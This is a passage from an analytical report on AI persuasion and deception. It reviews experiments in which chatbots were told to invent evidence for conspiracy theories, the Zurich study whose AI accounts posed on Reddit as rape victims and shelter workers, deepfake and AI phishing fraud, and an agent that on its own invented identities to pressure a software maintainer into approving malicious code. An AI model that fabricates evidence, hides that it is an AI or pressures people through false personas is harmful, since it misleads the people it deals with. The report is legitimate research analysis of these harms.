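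Lying did not seem to reduce people's trust in the chatbot much. In the first experiment, people rated the bunking chatbot's arguments at 4.11 out of 5 and the debunking chatbot's at 3.84. Trust in AI rose after both kinds of conversation, by 0.51 points on a seven-point scale after bunking and 0.37 after debunking. One likely reason is that the bunking chatbot agreed with something people already half believed. But when Costello and colleagues pooled all four experiments and kept only the conversations in which the chatbot argued as instructed, the debunking chatbot received slightly better ratings. The results therefore show only that people didn't rate the misleading chatbot much lower, not that they preferred it.

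In the fourth experiment, participants wrote a mock social media post before and after the conversation and said how likely they would be to share it. After debunking, the share who would publish a post supporting the theory fell by 23.9 percentage points. After bunking by the most effective model, that share rose by 8.8 points, which could be due to chance. People can apparently come to think a theory more likely without wanting to defend it in public.

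All of these participants were undecided, which probably made them easier to persuade. Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026), in *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation*, reread the conversations from the 2024 experiments, whose participants did believe their theories. The most committed participants often resisted, and some dismissed the chatbot as naive. One said the chatbot saw everything as "sunshine and rainbows".

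### What happened when people learned the truth

Before they left, everyone in the bunking groups read that the AI might have used false or fabricated information. They then talked to a second chatbot, which had the full transcript and instructions to rebut each false claim. In the first experiment, belief fell by 17.7 points, to below its starting level.

This is close to a disclosure test, and bunking failed it. In the fourth experiment, the researchers also gave the debunking groups the corrective conversation, and the effect of debunking persisted. One would expect this pattern if debunking worked mainly by giving people good reasons and bunking depended on people not knowing that the evidence was unreliable.

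The second chatbot argued as well as disclosed, so the test cannot isolate the effect of disclosure. Its rebuttals would push people away from the theory, which would undo the effect of bunking and reinforce that of debunking. A better test would tell people only that the first chatbot had been free to invent evidence, and then ask them to rate the theory again. The correction also came within minutes, whereas someone misled by a chatbot at home may never receive one.

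### Right and wrong answers in a quiz

Quiz questions make it easier to tell who was misled, because most have a known answer. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) recruited 888 people to take a ten-question quiz with two options per question. (The paper is often cited under Philipp Schoenegger, one of its lead authors.) Some took the quiz alone, while the rest exchanged messages with either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person. For each question, the adviser was randomly assigned to argue for the right answer or the wrong one. Quiz-takers earned money for correct answers, and human advisers earned money for persuading them. The quiz-takers knew that their partner might be a human or an AI and that the advice might not be helpful.

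People working alone answered 70.2% of questions correctly. Accuracy rose by 12.2 percentage points when Claude argued for the right answer and fell by 15.1 when it argued for the wrong one. The paid humans moved accuracy by 7.8 points in each direction. In a follow-up with DeepSeek v3, honest advice raised accuracy by 8.3 points and dishonest advice lowered it by 17.5.

Honest advice had less room to change people's accuracy than dishonest advice did, so the larger effect of dishonest advice doesn't show that AI is better at deceiving people than at informing them. People working alone got 29.8% of questions wrong, so honest advice could have raised accuracy by at most 29.8 percentage points, and Claude's achieved 41% of that. Dishonest advice could have lowered accuracy by up to 70.2 points, and Claude's achieved 22% of that. The share for honest advice was nearly twice as large, presumably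 in part because people who choose the wrong one of two answers are often guessing and are easy to correct.

Quiz-takers also became harder to mislead as the quiz went on. With each further question, they followed Claude's wrong advice about 1.6 percentage points less often, but there was no clear drop in how often they followed its right advice. After people had stayed at least 80% confident in the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one, they followed its advice 60.5% of the time, compared with 72.6% otherwise. There was no such drop for human advisers.

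But these people could catch Claude out because they already knew an answer. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* describes what happens when people can't check. Participants discussed reasoning problems with a chatbot that was always right, always wrong or right half the time. Those who saw the correct answer after each conversation followed the reliable chatbot 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21%. Without that feedback, the unreliable chatbot convinced participants 48% of the time, and the reliable one did no better. Someone who hears about classified documents on chemical spraying is in much the same position as the participants without feedback.

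### Taking the lies away

A chatbot can argue for a wrong answer or a conspiracy theory while saying many true things, so neither experiment described so far shows how much of a chatbot's influence comes from false statements. In their third experiment, Costello and colleagues used the ordinary GPT-4o again, but no longer allowed it to invent evidence and told it to make only accurate and truthful arguments. Debunking worked as well as before, while bunking raised belief by only 4.55 points.

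A simple subtraction then gives an estimate of what falsehood added:

*effect with lying allowed − effect with only accurate claims = part due to falsehood*

For bunking, this is 11.9 − 4.55 = 7.35 points, or 62% of the original effect. However, the instruction to be truthful also changed which side the chatbot took. In 14.8% of the bunking conversations, it did not argue for the theory, and belief fell by 14.4 points. In many of these, it began by setting out the facts and ended up arguing against the theory. Where the chatbot did argue for the theory, it kept 64% of its original effect, or about 7.6 points.

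| | All conversations | Only those where the chatbot argued for the theory |
|---|---|---|
| Lying allowed | 11.9 | 11.9 |
| Accurate claims only | 4.55 | about 7.6 |
| Part due to falsehood | 7.35 (62%) | about 4.3 (36%) |

The 36% is closer to what false statements added to an argument, because it excludes the conversations in which the chatbot changed sides. It is probably somewhat too low, because the chatbot is most likely to have changed sides on theories with little true evidence for them, where lies would have helped most. The 62% is the relevant figure for somebody who wants to spread a conspiracy theory, since a chatbot that sometimes argues for the other side is less useful to them.

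The estimate compares separate experiments, and Costello and colleagues did not preregister the third. Its participants were about eleven years younger on average than those in the second. The age difference is unlikely to explain the drop, since debunking had much the same effect in both experiments and age did not predict how much people's beliefs changed.

Other evidence from the same paper suggests that falsehood added less. In the second experiment, the most accurate quarter of bunking conversations still raised belief by 11.5 points, almost the same as the average. These conversations may have been about theories with more true material to draw on. But in the third experiment, the most accurate quarter raised belief by only 5.1 points, so the instruction may have weakened the chatbot in some way besides removing its false claims. For example, a chatbot told to be truthful may add caveats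 or concede that most experts disagree.

The fourth experiment compared four leading models from early 2026, all of which were allowed to invent evidence. An automated fact-checker rated the claims they made in support of the conspiracy theories.

| Model | Argued for the theory as instructed | Supporting claims rated false | Change in belief (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 41% | +23.2 |
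| Grok 4 | 94% | 82% | +20.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 89% | +16.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 21% | 4% | −14.0 |

Among the three models that mostly did as instructed, the one with the smallest share of false claims had the largest effect. Three models that differ in many other ways can't establish a trend, but these results don't suggest that more lying produces more influence. This is consistent with the political experiments, in which false claims had no special persuasive power.

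GPT-5.2 argued against the theory in 62.5% of its bunking conversations and openly declined in another 15.6%. As a result, its participants believed the theory less afterwards, even though the researchers had asked the model to increase their belief. Developers can evidently build a capable model that resists this kind of instruction, although the other three companies' models did not. A subtraction has to separate refusals from weak arguments, because without the compliance figures, a reader might conclude from GPT-5.2's result that true claims are useless for promoting conspiracy theories.

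### Eight deceptive strategies against plain facts

The subtraction is better controlled when people are randomly assigned to read a deceptive or an honest argument for the same claim. Yeo, Jin and colleagues (2026) did this in *Can LLMs Persuade Humans with Deception?*, with 602 people and ten topics, such as lab-grown meat and self-driving cars. Participants rated their agreement with a claim, read one message of 250 to 300 words written by Claude Sonnet 4, and rated the claim again. One group read messages that used only factual information. Eight other groups each read messages built on a single deceptive strategy, and another group read messages that combined three of those strategies.

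The researchers and several language models identified the eight strategies by sorting through 3,360 AI-written arguments. Two rely on fabrication or distortion. Information manipulation means inventing facts or presenting them selectively, and authority misuse means claiming the support of experts who never gave it or know nothing about the subject. Three involve bad reasoning: logical fallacies, changing the subject ("topic manipulation"), and uncertainty exploitation, which means keeping a claim vague and leaving the reader to disprove it. The remaining three are emotional manipulation, appeals to social norms, and slanted framing. The word "deceptive" doesn't fit all eight well. For instance, one example of an appeal to social norms is that most developed countries already register drones, which might be true and even relevant.

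Only two strategies clearly beat the factual messages, and only when the message contradicted what the reader already thought. In those cases, information manipulation moved people in the intended direction 69.7% of the time, and uncertainty exploitation did so 57.3% of the time. The combined messages did no better than the strongest single strategy. With only about 60 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed small effects, and guilt or flattery might need a longer conversation to work, rather than a single message.

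Yeo and colleagues also asked ten people to think aloud as they read messages using the two successful strategies. Several accepted a plausible story while doubting its details. One found a statistic "too absurdly high" but decided the situation it described was possible. Another, who strongly opposed a ban on petrol cars, read that electric cars would cut toxic emissions by more than 90%. This participant wasn't sure the figures were real but still moved to a neutral position.

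Ten interviews can't show how common this is, but they cast some doubt on the idea that a false claim persuades only people who believe it. An invented figure can draw readers' attention to a causal link that they then find plausible without the figure. Telling them the figure is false would not necessarily change their minds back. The corrections in the conspiracy experiments may have succeeded because they challenged the whole case and revealed that the first chatbot had misled people.

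### What the subtraction misses

Subtracting the effect of a truthful chatbot from that of an untruthful one measures how much false statements contribute, but deception also includes *paltering*, which is misleading people with true statements, like Marta's remark that a firm "has doubled gifts before". A chatbot could point out that NASA wiped its original tapes of the first moonwalk without mentioning that copies of the broadcast survive. Costello and colleagues think their truthful bunking chatbot worked largely this way, by picking suggestive facts and omitting the context. If they are right, some or most of the 7.6 points that remained without the lies also came from deception.

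Selecting facts is only one way to mislead with the truth. *JANUS* (2026), a test of how language models distort accurate information when they have a goal, draws on earlier research showing that the order of arguments and the precision of numbers also affect how people interpret them. Checking each claim separately would not catch these effects. Jones and Bergen noted in 2024 that deception by artfully arranged facts would be harder to detect and counter than outright falsehood. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026) reviewed 50 tests of deception in language models and found that most concern fabrication, while few cover omission or misleading implication.

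Errors that the model can't detect also distort the subtraction, because an instruction to be truthful doesn't remove them. If the model repeats a mistake from its training data, the mistake stays in the "truthful" version and its effect is counted as an effect of truth. The fact-checker in the conspiracy experiments was itself a language model with web access, so it may have missed some of these errors too.

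Distinguishing a chatbot's mistakes from its lies requires knowing both whether a statement was true and how likely the model rated it to be true. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) proposes a measure that compares the probability a model assigns to a statement with what it tells the user. A chatbot that presents a forged document as real is much closer to lying if it assigned the document a 5% chance of being genuine than if it assigned a 95% chance.

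## AI accounts posing as people on Reddit

The people who discussed conspiracy theories with a chatbot knew it was an AI, so any false claims it made could only be about the subject. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers linked to the University of Zurich ran an experiment that also deceived people about who was speaking. They had language models write comments for accounts on Reddit, a network of online forums, and let other users take those accounts for people. Some accounts described experiences that no AI could have had.

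The experiment took place on r/ChangeMyView, a forum with almost four million users. Someone posts an opinion, and others try to argue them out of it. If a reply makes the poster reconsider, the poster awards it a "delta". The forum's rules ban AI-generated comments, so users had good reason to expect replies from humans.

### How the accounts produced their replies

The researchers, who have remained anonymous, described their method in a short draft paper, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025). Software skipped any post that required knowledge of events after 2023 and randomly assigned the others to one of three kinds of reply:

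- *Generic* replies came from models that saw only the post.
- *Personalised* replies came from models that also received a profile of the poster. Another model had read the poster's last 100 posts and comments and guessed their gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics.
- *Community-aligned* replies came from a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had trained on comments that had earned deltas.

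A mix of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B wrote the generic and personalised replies. For each post, the AI wrote 16 candidate replies, and a judge model compared them in a knockout tournament. The winning reply was posted after a random delay, typically about 15 minutes. The researchers say one of them reviewed every comment to make sure it was not harmful or unethical.

The technology news site 404 Media published the researchers' instructions for the profiling model in *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. The researchers falsely told the model that the users had given informed consent, and also told it that it did not need to worry about ethics or privacy.

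### What the percentile measures

| Kind of reply | Comments that won a delta | Percentile among all users | Percentile among experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised | 18.0% | 99.4 | 98.2 |
| Generic | 16.8% | 98.7 | 96.5 |
| Community-aligned | 9.0% | 88.9 | 75.4 |
| Human comments | 2.7% | | |

The percentiles compare the AI's success rate with the rates of individual users who had written at least 30 comments in the year before the experiment. "Experts" had also earned at least 30 deltas before that year began. The personalised replies won deltas at a higher rate than about 99% of regular users, although more than four in five of these replies earned no delta. Personalisation added only 1.2 percentage points to the success rate, which could easily be chance. It also added little in the political experiments.

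The AI accounts commented on 1,061 posts, but the researchers analysed only 478 because they discarded every post that later disappeared from the forum. Posters who stay to discuss their view may be more likely to award a delta and less likely to have their post disappear. If so, discarding the missing posts would raise the AI's rate, and the researchers don't say whether they filtered the human comments in the same way. However, the AI's sixfold lead is so large that this probably doesn't explain all of it.

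A delta is also a loose measure of changed minds. *Change My View?* (2026) distinguishes posters who abandon their view from those who revise it and those who merely concede a good point. In an example from the Zurich paper, a poster who wants higher pay for teachers of scarce subjects awards a delta to a commenter who raised "factors that I previously ignored", but the poster may still want the pay rise. Posters didn't rate their opinions on a scale before and after, so there is no way to convert these results into the percentage points used in the political experiments.

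### An argument and a false witness

404 Media quoted several of the comments in *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*. One account posed as a male victim of statutory rape at 15. Another wrote "as a Black man" and criticised the Black Lives Matter movement, and a third claimed to work at a domestic violence shelter. The forum's moderators also found an account posing as a trauma counsellor specialising in abuse.

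A comment from an AI account posing as a person can contain both an argument, which anyone can examine no matter who wrote it, and a claim of personal experience, which readers are supposed to accept as evidence. To tell whether the argument depends on the false identity, one can remove the identity and ask whether the reader still has the same reason to change their mind.

One account posed as a shelter worker and claimed to have "seen firsthand" that setting men against women hurts the most vulnerable people. Without the invented job, the claim is an assertion without evidence. Another account posed as a male rape victim and compared his own mild after-effects with those of women he had known, whom rape had changed far more. The argument relied on these experiences as evidence, but he and the women were invented.

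In other comments, the argument doesn't depend on the claimed identity. One account objected to a view that it said would put the educated in charge. It claimed to work in tech and argued that a plumber who deals with a city's pipes every day probably understands the failings of local government. The point about the plumber is no weaker if the tech job is invented. But the comment also cited construction workers the writer had supposedly met, so a single comment can combine invented evidence with an argument that readers can check for themselves.

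The account posing as a Black man is a harder case. Its comment pointed out that Black people do not own the media companies that helped the movement spread, which a reader could check without knowing who wrote it. The account's claimed race adds nothing to the claim, but some readers would consider the remark if it came from a Black man and dismiss it as prejudice if it came from a white stranger.

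Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, analysed 1,532 of the accounts' comments, which Reddit had allowed the moderators to release. They found that 42.9% adopted an identity and 64.7% appealed to personal experience, while only 3.9% cited formal credentials. About three quarters also referred to outside sources that a reader could look up, such as laws or research. Another language model labelled the comments, but Jaidka and Ahmed checked 100 of the identity labels and found no systematic errors.

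These figures on how often the accounts invented a witness don't measure how much the inventions helped, because Jaidka and Ahmed did not match comments to deltas. Even matched data would be hard to interpret, since the models presumably invented more experiences when the subject was personal, and people may award deltas more or less readily on such subjects. Measuring the effect of a false witness would require randomly assigning posters to see the same argument with or without one.

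These comments are deceptive under either definition discussed earlier. A researcher read each comment and knew that no shelter worker had written it, so this holds whether or not a language model can intend to mislead.

### Exposure and withdrawal

The researchers told the moderators about the experiment in March 2025, after it had ended, and the moderators told the forum on 26 April. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) quotes the researchers as saying that disclosing the AI "would have rendered the study unfeasible". The researchers apologised for breaking the forum's rules but said the subject was important enough to justify breaking them. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called the experiment one of the worst violations of research ethics she had seen.

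The moderators complained to the university and asked it to block publication. The university gave the principal investigator a formal warning, but replied that the risks were minimal and that suppressing the results was "not proportionate to the importance of the insights the study yields". Reddit banned the accounts, and its chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and announced formal legal demands.

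Within days, the researchers decided not to publish. According to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*, they offered the forum a "full and deeply felt apology" and said they had permanently stopped using the data. They also took the draft paper offline.

The researchers wrote in that paper that the university's ethics committee had approved the study. The university told 404 Media that the committee had called the plan "exceptionally challenging" and advised the researchers to justify it better, inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules. The advice was not binding. The university later distanced itself further, saying in Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries* that the lead researcher had left in September 2024, before beginning the experiment.

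The paper also reported that users never raised concerns that AI might have written the comments. Reddit's own systems, which could look for signs other than the text, did better at detecting the accounts. Pursuit's *We can't tell if we're being persuaded* reports that Reddit had removed 21 of the 34 accounts, and a Reddit spokesperson told Research Live that the company had identified most of them before the researchers came forward.

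The moderators' announcement, made after the fact, drew about 1,500 comments, many of them about trust. It could also have served as a disclosure test, but nobody seems to have asked the posters who had awarded deltas to the AI accounts whether they still stood by those awards.

### OpenAI's rating of arguments from the same forum

OpenAI had already used r/ChangeMyView to test its models without posting anything there. The models wrote replies to posts from a downloaded copy of the forum, and contractors rated how good the arguments were. According to Linch, GPT-4o's arguments ranked at about the 78th percentile of the human ones.

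The 20-point difference between OpenAI's result and that of the Zurich accounts, which reached the 98th percentile or higher, can't simply be attributed to lying, because the two percentiles rank different things. OpenAI had contractors rate the quality of arguments on subjects where they may have had no firm view, then compared those arguments with one another. In the Zurich experiment, posters decided whether a reply had changed an opinion they had published themselves, and the researchers compared the accounts' success rates with those of regular users.

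The replies differed in other ways too. The Zurich accounts posted the best of 16 drafts, often had a profile of the reader to draw on, and could win a delta later in the discussion. Linch describes the live experiment as a test of GPT-4o, but two other companies' models helped to write the most successful replies. Any of these differences could have raised the result even if the accounts had not invented any victims.

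Gaps in percentile rank are also a poor measure of differences in influence. In the Zurich results, the community-aligned replies succeeded half as often as the personalised ones, yet ranked only about ten percentiles lower among all users. Most users win very few deltas, so even a modest success rate puts a commenter near the top, where large differences in success produce only small differences in rank. A gap of twenty percentiles could therefore correspond to a large or a small difference in influence, depending on where it falls on the scale.

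### Whether it helped to hide the AI

Every account concealed that an AI was writing, whether or not it also invented a life story. That concealment alone might have made the accounts more persuasive. A commenter on Retraction Watch wrote that they could change their mind online only if they felt they were talking to a person, and would become unpersuadable if AI became common.

Experiments mostly suggest the opposite. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which people discussed matters of opinion, such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. Some were led to believe their partner was an AI and others that it was a person, but a language model wrote all the replies. People who believed they were talking to an AI argued back less, and their opinions moved more. In pilot studies, participants rated AI as harder to persuade than a person, and many thought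 it had no real opinion or a fixed one, so there seemed little point in trying to change its mind.

Few people care much about when they exercise, and the effect might not hold for something that matters more to them. An experiment with 955 people tested more firmly held beliefs, including conspiracy theories. PsyPost's *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* reports that GPT-4o weakened these beliefs whether or not people recognised it as an AI. The labelling research that Hackenburg and colleagues cite suggests the same is true of single messages.

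When a message consists of arguments, hiding that an AI wrote it seems to gain little and may even make it less influential. Hiding this matters much more when the message relies on personal experience. A comment labelled as AI-written can still explain why a plumber might understand local government, but if it says its author worked in a shelter, readers will see at once that the claim is false. On r/ChangeMyView, hiding the AI probably helped mainly by making the invented experiences believable. It also kept the comments on the forum, since moderators would have removed anything openly written by AI.

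Suspicious users can ask whether an account is an AI, but the answer is unreliable. AISI's *RealityTest* collected 3,152 questions that people would use to find out whether they were talking to an AI. Only 31% asked directly, while others were questions such as "Are you married?". When asked directly, text models disclosed that they were AI in 8% to 92% of replies, depending on the model. Adding "Never say you are AI" to a model's instructions cut disclosure to between 3% and 27%. Claude Opus's rate fell from nearly 90% to under 5%.

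Giving a model a role can lead it to hide that it is an AI, even without an instruction to conceal anything. Diep (2025) asked 16 openly available models about their knowledge and expertise. They acknowledged being AI in more than 99% of replies under neutral instructions, but in only 36.2% when playing a professional. A model asked to write as a trauma counsellor may therefore claim a counsellor's training and experience without being told to. Neither study measured influence, but both suggest that an operator could easily get many models to falsely claim first-hand experience.

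### Whether lying made the experiment more realistic

Linch agrees that the Zurich experiment was unethical and unfair, but argues that this makes it more realistic. People who use AI to seize power or cause some other catastrophe will almost certainly lie too. A laboratory test with honest models and consenting participants leaves out methods that such people would use, so it may underestimate the danger. Linch was struck more by how easily the models lied than by the exact percentile.

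The researchers were partly responsible for how easily the models lied. Jaidka and Ahmed note that at least some of the models had instructions to disregard ethics, and a person then reviewed the comments. The experiment shows what models will write for someone who doesn't mind them lying, which is still the case that matters for Linch's worry.

An experiment of this kind measures fraud as well as persuasive skill, which is a problem for Linch's argument. An account that can claim to be a rape victim one day and a shelter worker the next has an advantage over someone limited to one life, even if it argues no better. Some of the human users no doubt invented things too, but the researchers didn't measure how many. A fair test of skill would apply the same rule about inventing experiences to both sides. A person free to lie might also win far more than 3% of the time.

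Linch is right to want the combined effect measured if the question is how much a dishonest campaign could achieve, but that figure can't show that AI argues better than 99% of people. The researchers also didn't need lies to get a realistic setting. They could have forbidden the models to claim any personal experience and still studied unpaid users discussing opinions they really held. One moderator told Retraction Watch that the forum was happy to help researchers who asked first.

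The setting was also unusually favourable to influence of any kind, because people post on r/ChangeMyView to invite strangers to challenge their views. A campaign would mostly have to reach people who had not invited this. Kalla (2026) found in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* that a chatbot arguing covertly for eight weeks moved opinions far less than a single openly persuasive conversation did.

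## Fraud by deepfake and false identity

In January 2024, criminals used *deepfakes*, which are images, video or audio of a person that AI has generated or altered, to defraud the engineering firm Arup. An employee in its Hong Kong office sent them HK$200 million (about US$25.6 million) after a video call with what looked like the firm's chief financial officer and several colleagues. Unlike the AI accounts on Reddit, which posed as invented people and then had to argue for a view, the criminals posed as real people and hardly argued.

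### How the fraud on Arup worked

The employee worked in the finance department. According to Kong's *‘Everyone looked real’*, in mid-January he received a message about a secret transaction, apparently from the chief financial officer in the UK. The secrecy made him suspect phishing, in which criminals send messages under a false identity to get money, passwords or access. Chen and Magramo's *Finance worker pays out $25 million after video call* reports that he dropped his doubts after joining a group video call, because the other people on it looked and sounded like colleagues he knew.

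Everyone on the call except him was fake. Police said the scammers had imitated the executives using video and audio from YouTube, according to Hong Kong Free Press (2024). The Hong Kong government's *LCQ9*, a written reply to a legislator in June 2024, adds that the scammers had recorded the meeting in advance, so the employee had no real interaction with anyone. They ended the call on a pretext and sent further orders by instant message. The employee recalled that the "CFO" spent most of the call telling him to move money to various accounts and then left in a hurry, according to The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper.

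He made 15 transfers to five local bank accounts within a week and discovered the fraud when he checked with head office. The police received a report on 29 January and were still investigating that June. In May, Fortune (2024) named Arup as the victim. In the World Economic Forum's *‘This happens more frequently than people realize’* (2025), Arup's chief information officer, Rob Greig, said the criminals had not compromised any of the firm's systems. Greig called the fraud "technology-enhanced social engineering".

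Greig later tried to make a live deepfake of himself with free software. It took about 45 minutes and wasn't very convincing, but many people would not spot a better one. The World Economic Forum (2025) puts people's accuracy at spotting deepfakes at 55% to 60%, compared with about 50% for guessing. Hong Kong police therefore advise people to test the caller, for example by asking them to turn their head or answer a question that only the real person could. Either test would have exposed Arup's "CFO", which was a recording and could not respond.

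### What moved the employee

The scammers hid who they were and what the money was for, so nearly everything the employee believed about the call was false. It is less obvious whether he acted on reasons he could weigh. An order from the chief financial officer is normally a good reason for a finance worker to make a payment, and he doubted the message until he had what looked like better evidence.

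However, that evidence was about who was asking for the payment, not whether paying was a good idea. None of the police accounts mentions an argument for the investment, and he could not have got one by asking a recording. He was using his judgment, but on evidence the scammers had forged.

Disclosure would almost certainly have ended the fraud, judging by the employee's behaviour. He was wary while he suspected the sender was an impostor, paid once he no longer did, and realised he had lost the money when he checked with head office. By this report's definitions, he was deceived.

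### The case for calling it persuasion

Construction Briefing wrote that the scammers "persuaded" the employee to make the transfers, and the word partly fits because they used known methods of influence. The psychologist Robert Cialdini's list of influence principles includes authority, social proof (people follow what others seem to accept) and scarcity. The scammers used the authority of a senior executive, surrounded him with colleagues who apparently saw nothing wrong, and added urgency and secrecy. The executive's rank mattered, since an equally good deepfake of a trainee would probably not have got anyone to transfer HK$200 million. Tyler Chan, a senior inspector in Hong Kong's cybercrime bureau, told The Standard that fraudsters pose as supervisors because subordinates generally don't interrupt them, and pretend to be busy so that victims skip their questions.

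But most of these techniques would fail without the false identities. The caller would be a stranger with no authority over the employee and no colleagues to support him. His urgency would give the employee no reason to rush, and his request for secrecy would be a warning sign, as it was in the first message.

A real chief financial officer could have used the same hurry and secrecy, and the employee might well have paid, so rank and pressure can move people without a lie. But rushing someone so that they don't ask questions is closer to manipulation than to persuasion, because it works by keeping them from thinking about the request. These techniques therefore support a charge of manipulation in addition to deception. They also helped protect the deception, since an employee with time to ask questions might have discovered it sooner.

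A more recent case seems to have followed a similar pattern. US prosecutors have charged three people over a $129 million fraud, according to *Three charged after impersonating CEOs and attorneys in $129 million deepfake fraud* (Woollacott, 2026). *A fake CEO, then a fake lawyer* (Heaton, 2026) describes the alleged method. A cloned voice of the chief executive tells an employee about a confidential deal and says the firm's lawyers will be in touch, and then a fake lawyer rings with the bank details. Heaton thinks the second voice was meant to stop anyone checking. No court has convicted any of the three on these charges, and lawyers for one deny the allegations.

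### What official figures show about AI's part

The FBI counted complaints about AI-related fraud separately for the first time in its report on 2025. It received 22,364 complaints that referred to AI, with losses of more than $893 million, according to PPC Land. That was about 2% of the 1,008,597 complaints about online crime that the FBI's complaint centre received that year, and about 4% of the $20.877 billion in total losses. The FBI's examples of how scammers use AI include fake social media profiles, cloned voices, forged identity documents and videos of public figures or relatives, according to KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026).

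Impersonating an executive accounts for only a small part of this. Investment scams, some of which build up a relationship over weeks, made up $632 million of the AI-related losses, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*. That leaves about $261 million for every other kind of fraud. Business email compromise, in which criminals typically pose as an executive or supplier, cost victims more than $3 billion in total, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Over $17bn Lost to Cyber Fraud in the Last Year, Warns FBI*. Even if all of the $261 million came from business email compromise, AI would account for less than 9% of those losses.

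The FBI acknowledges that these percentages may be too low. Victims can report AI only if they notice or suspect it, and someone who receives a fluent email has no way of knowing whether AI wrote it. Some victims may also wrongly blame AI for a voice that a human mimic produced.

A more basic problem is that the $893 million is the whole loss in these cases, and AI did not necessarily cause all of it. Suppose a man sends $40,000, roughly the average loss per AI-related complaint, to a fake broker whose profile photo is AI-generated. He may have sent it because of the promised returns, and a photo stolen from a stranger's website might have worked just as well. What one would want to know is:

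*loss caused by AI = actual loss − loss the same criminals would have caused without AI*

The FBI's figures don't measure the last term, which could be large. In October 2026, the head of a Singapore-based firm transferred $36.3 million for a fake acquisition after scammers posed as the firm's chairman on WhatsApp, according to IBTimes UK's *Scammers Posed as Chairman of Singapore-Based Firm and Tricked CEO* (2026). The scammers stole more than Arup lost, without staging a meeting full of colleagues.

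In Arup's case, the employee distrusted the written message until the video call changed his mind. The deepfake was therefore probably responsible for most of the loss, unless the scammers would have found another way to reassure him.

### Experiments with phishing emails

Researchers can compare different kinds of phishing email by sending them to people and counting who clicks on the link. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, recruited 101 people, mostly through universities, and told them to expect targeted marketing emails. They randomly assigned them to four groups. One group received an ordinary phishing email, and another received an email that human experts had written to suit students and researchers. For the other two groups, an AI tool searched the web for information about each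 person and wrote them an individual email, with human help in one group.

*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger experiment on 7,741 employees of a German university, run as part of the university's regular security training. The AI emails also used information about each recipient found on the web. For comparison, a security researcher wrote 100 personalised emails by hand, spending seven minutes on each.

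| Kind of email | Clicked, Heiding and colleagues | Clicked, Czybik and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Generic, written by humans | 12% | 4.1% |
| Generic, written by AI | | 3.7% |
| Tailored, written by humans | 54% | 24.2% |
| Tailored, written by AI | 54% | 10.0% |
| Tailored, written by AI with human help | 56% | |

The tie at 54% in the smaller experiment is weak evidence that AI matches human experts. With about 25 people in a group, the margin of error is around 20 percentage points either way. The comparison was also uneven, because the experts sent the same email to their whole group while the AI wrote a separate one for each person.

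In the larger experiment, the human's emails had more than twice the click rate of the AI's. Czybik and colleagues used fairly small models that ran on their own computers, and they expect better models to get more clicks. The AI's advantage was that it reached more people. It wrote to 3,310 people at about 3 cents per email, and 330 of them clicked. The human's emails took nearly 12 hours to produce and got 24 clicks.

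Among similar staff, personalisation by AI seems to have multiplied the click rate by about 1.5 to 2. Czybik and colleagues' conclusion that it almost triples the rate overstates the effect, because only staff with information about them online could receive a personalised email, whereas most of the generic emails went to staff without any. Among staff who did have information online, generic emails had click rates between 3.3% and 7.6%, depending on the subgroup.

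That is still a larger benefit than in the political experiments or on Reddit, where personalisation added very little. This is probably because a detail such as someone's job title makes it more believable that an email comes from a colleague, but doesn't improve an argument about the pension age. In *Engineered Persuasion* (Francia, Hansen and colleagues, 2026), 180 American workers rated AI-written phishing emails that they knew to be simulated. They found the emails 2.4 points out of 100 more convincing for each of three added levels of detail the model had about their work. Correct details made an email more credible, while wrong or vague ones raised suspicion.

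Francia and colleagues distinguish the *pretext*, the invented story that makes a message look legitimate, from strategies such as authority and urgency that push the reader to act. Weak evidence suggests that a pretext can work with little pushing. The few recipients of personalised AI emails who answered a survey by Czybik and colleagues said they had felt little pressure to click, but the survey had only 19 complete responses across all kinds of email.

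Neither field experiment shows how often such emails lead to a loss. Clicking is a much smaller step than making a bank transfer, and some people may click out of curiosity. On the other hand, the university had warned its staff that a phishing exercise was coming, which probably made them more careful than usual.

### An AI agent that pressured a software maintainer

In all these cases, people decided to deceive and used AI to do it. In July 2026, an AI agent tried to deceive someone without being told to, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). During a test of its hacking abilities, the agent invented several online identities and used them to press the maintainer of a real software project to approve malicious code, but the maintainer refused.

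In this incident, which AISI has elsewhere described with the word "persuade", the agent tried to deceive the maintainer with false identities and manipulate them with pressure. This was not an attempt at persuasion in the narrow sense, because the agent hid what the code was for and its invented supporters gave the maintainer no genuine reason to approve it. A maintainer who knew that the accounts belonged to the agent and that the code was harmful would have had no reason to agree.

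It is harder to say whether the agent intended to deceive anyone. AISI cannot yet tell when the agent understood that its actions affected the real world, or how far it believed it was in a fictional test. If it took the maintainer for a character in an exercise, the traditional definition of deception is difficult to apply, because the agent may not have meant to mislead a real person. Krstić's functional definition is easier to apply because the false identities served to mislead whoever read the messages. The attempt failed, so the incident is evidence of what the model would try rather than how well it could do it.

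## Romance scams run by chatbots

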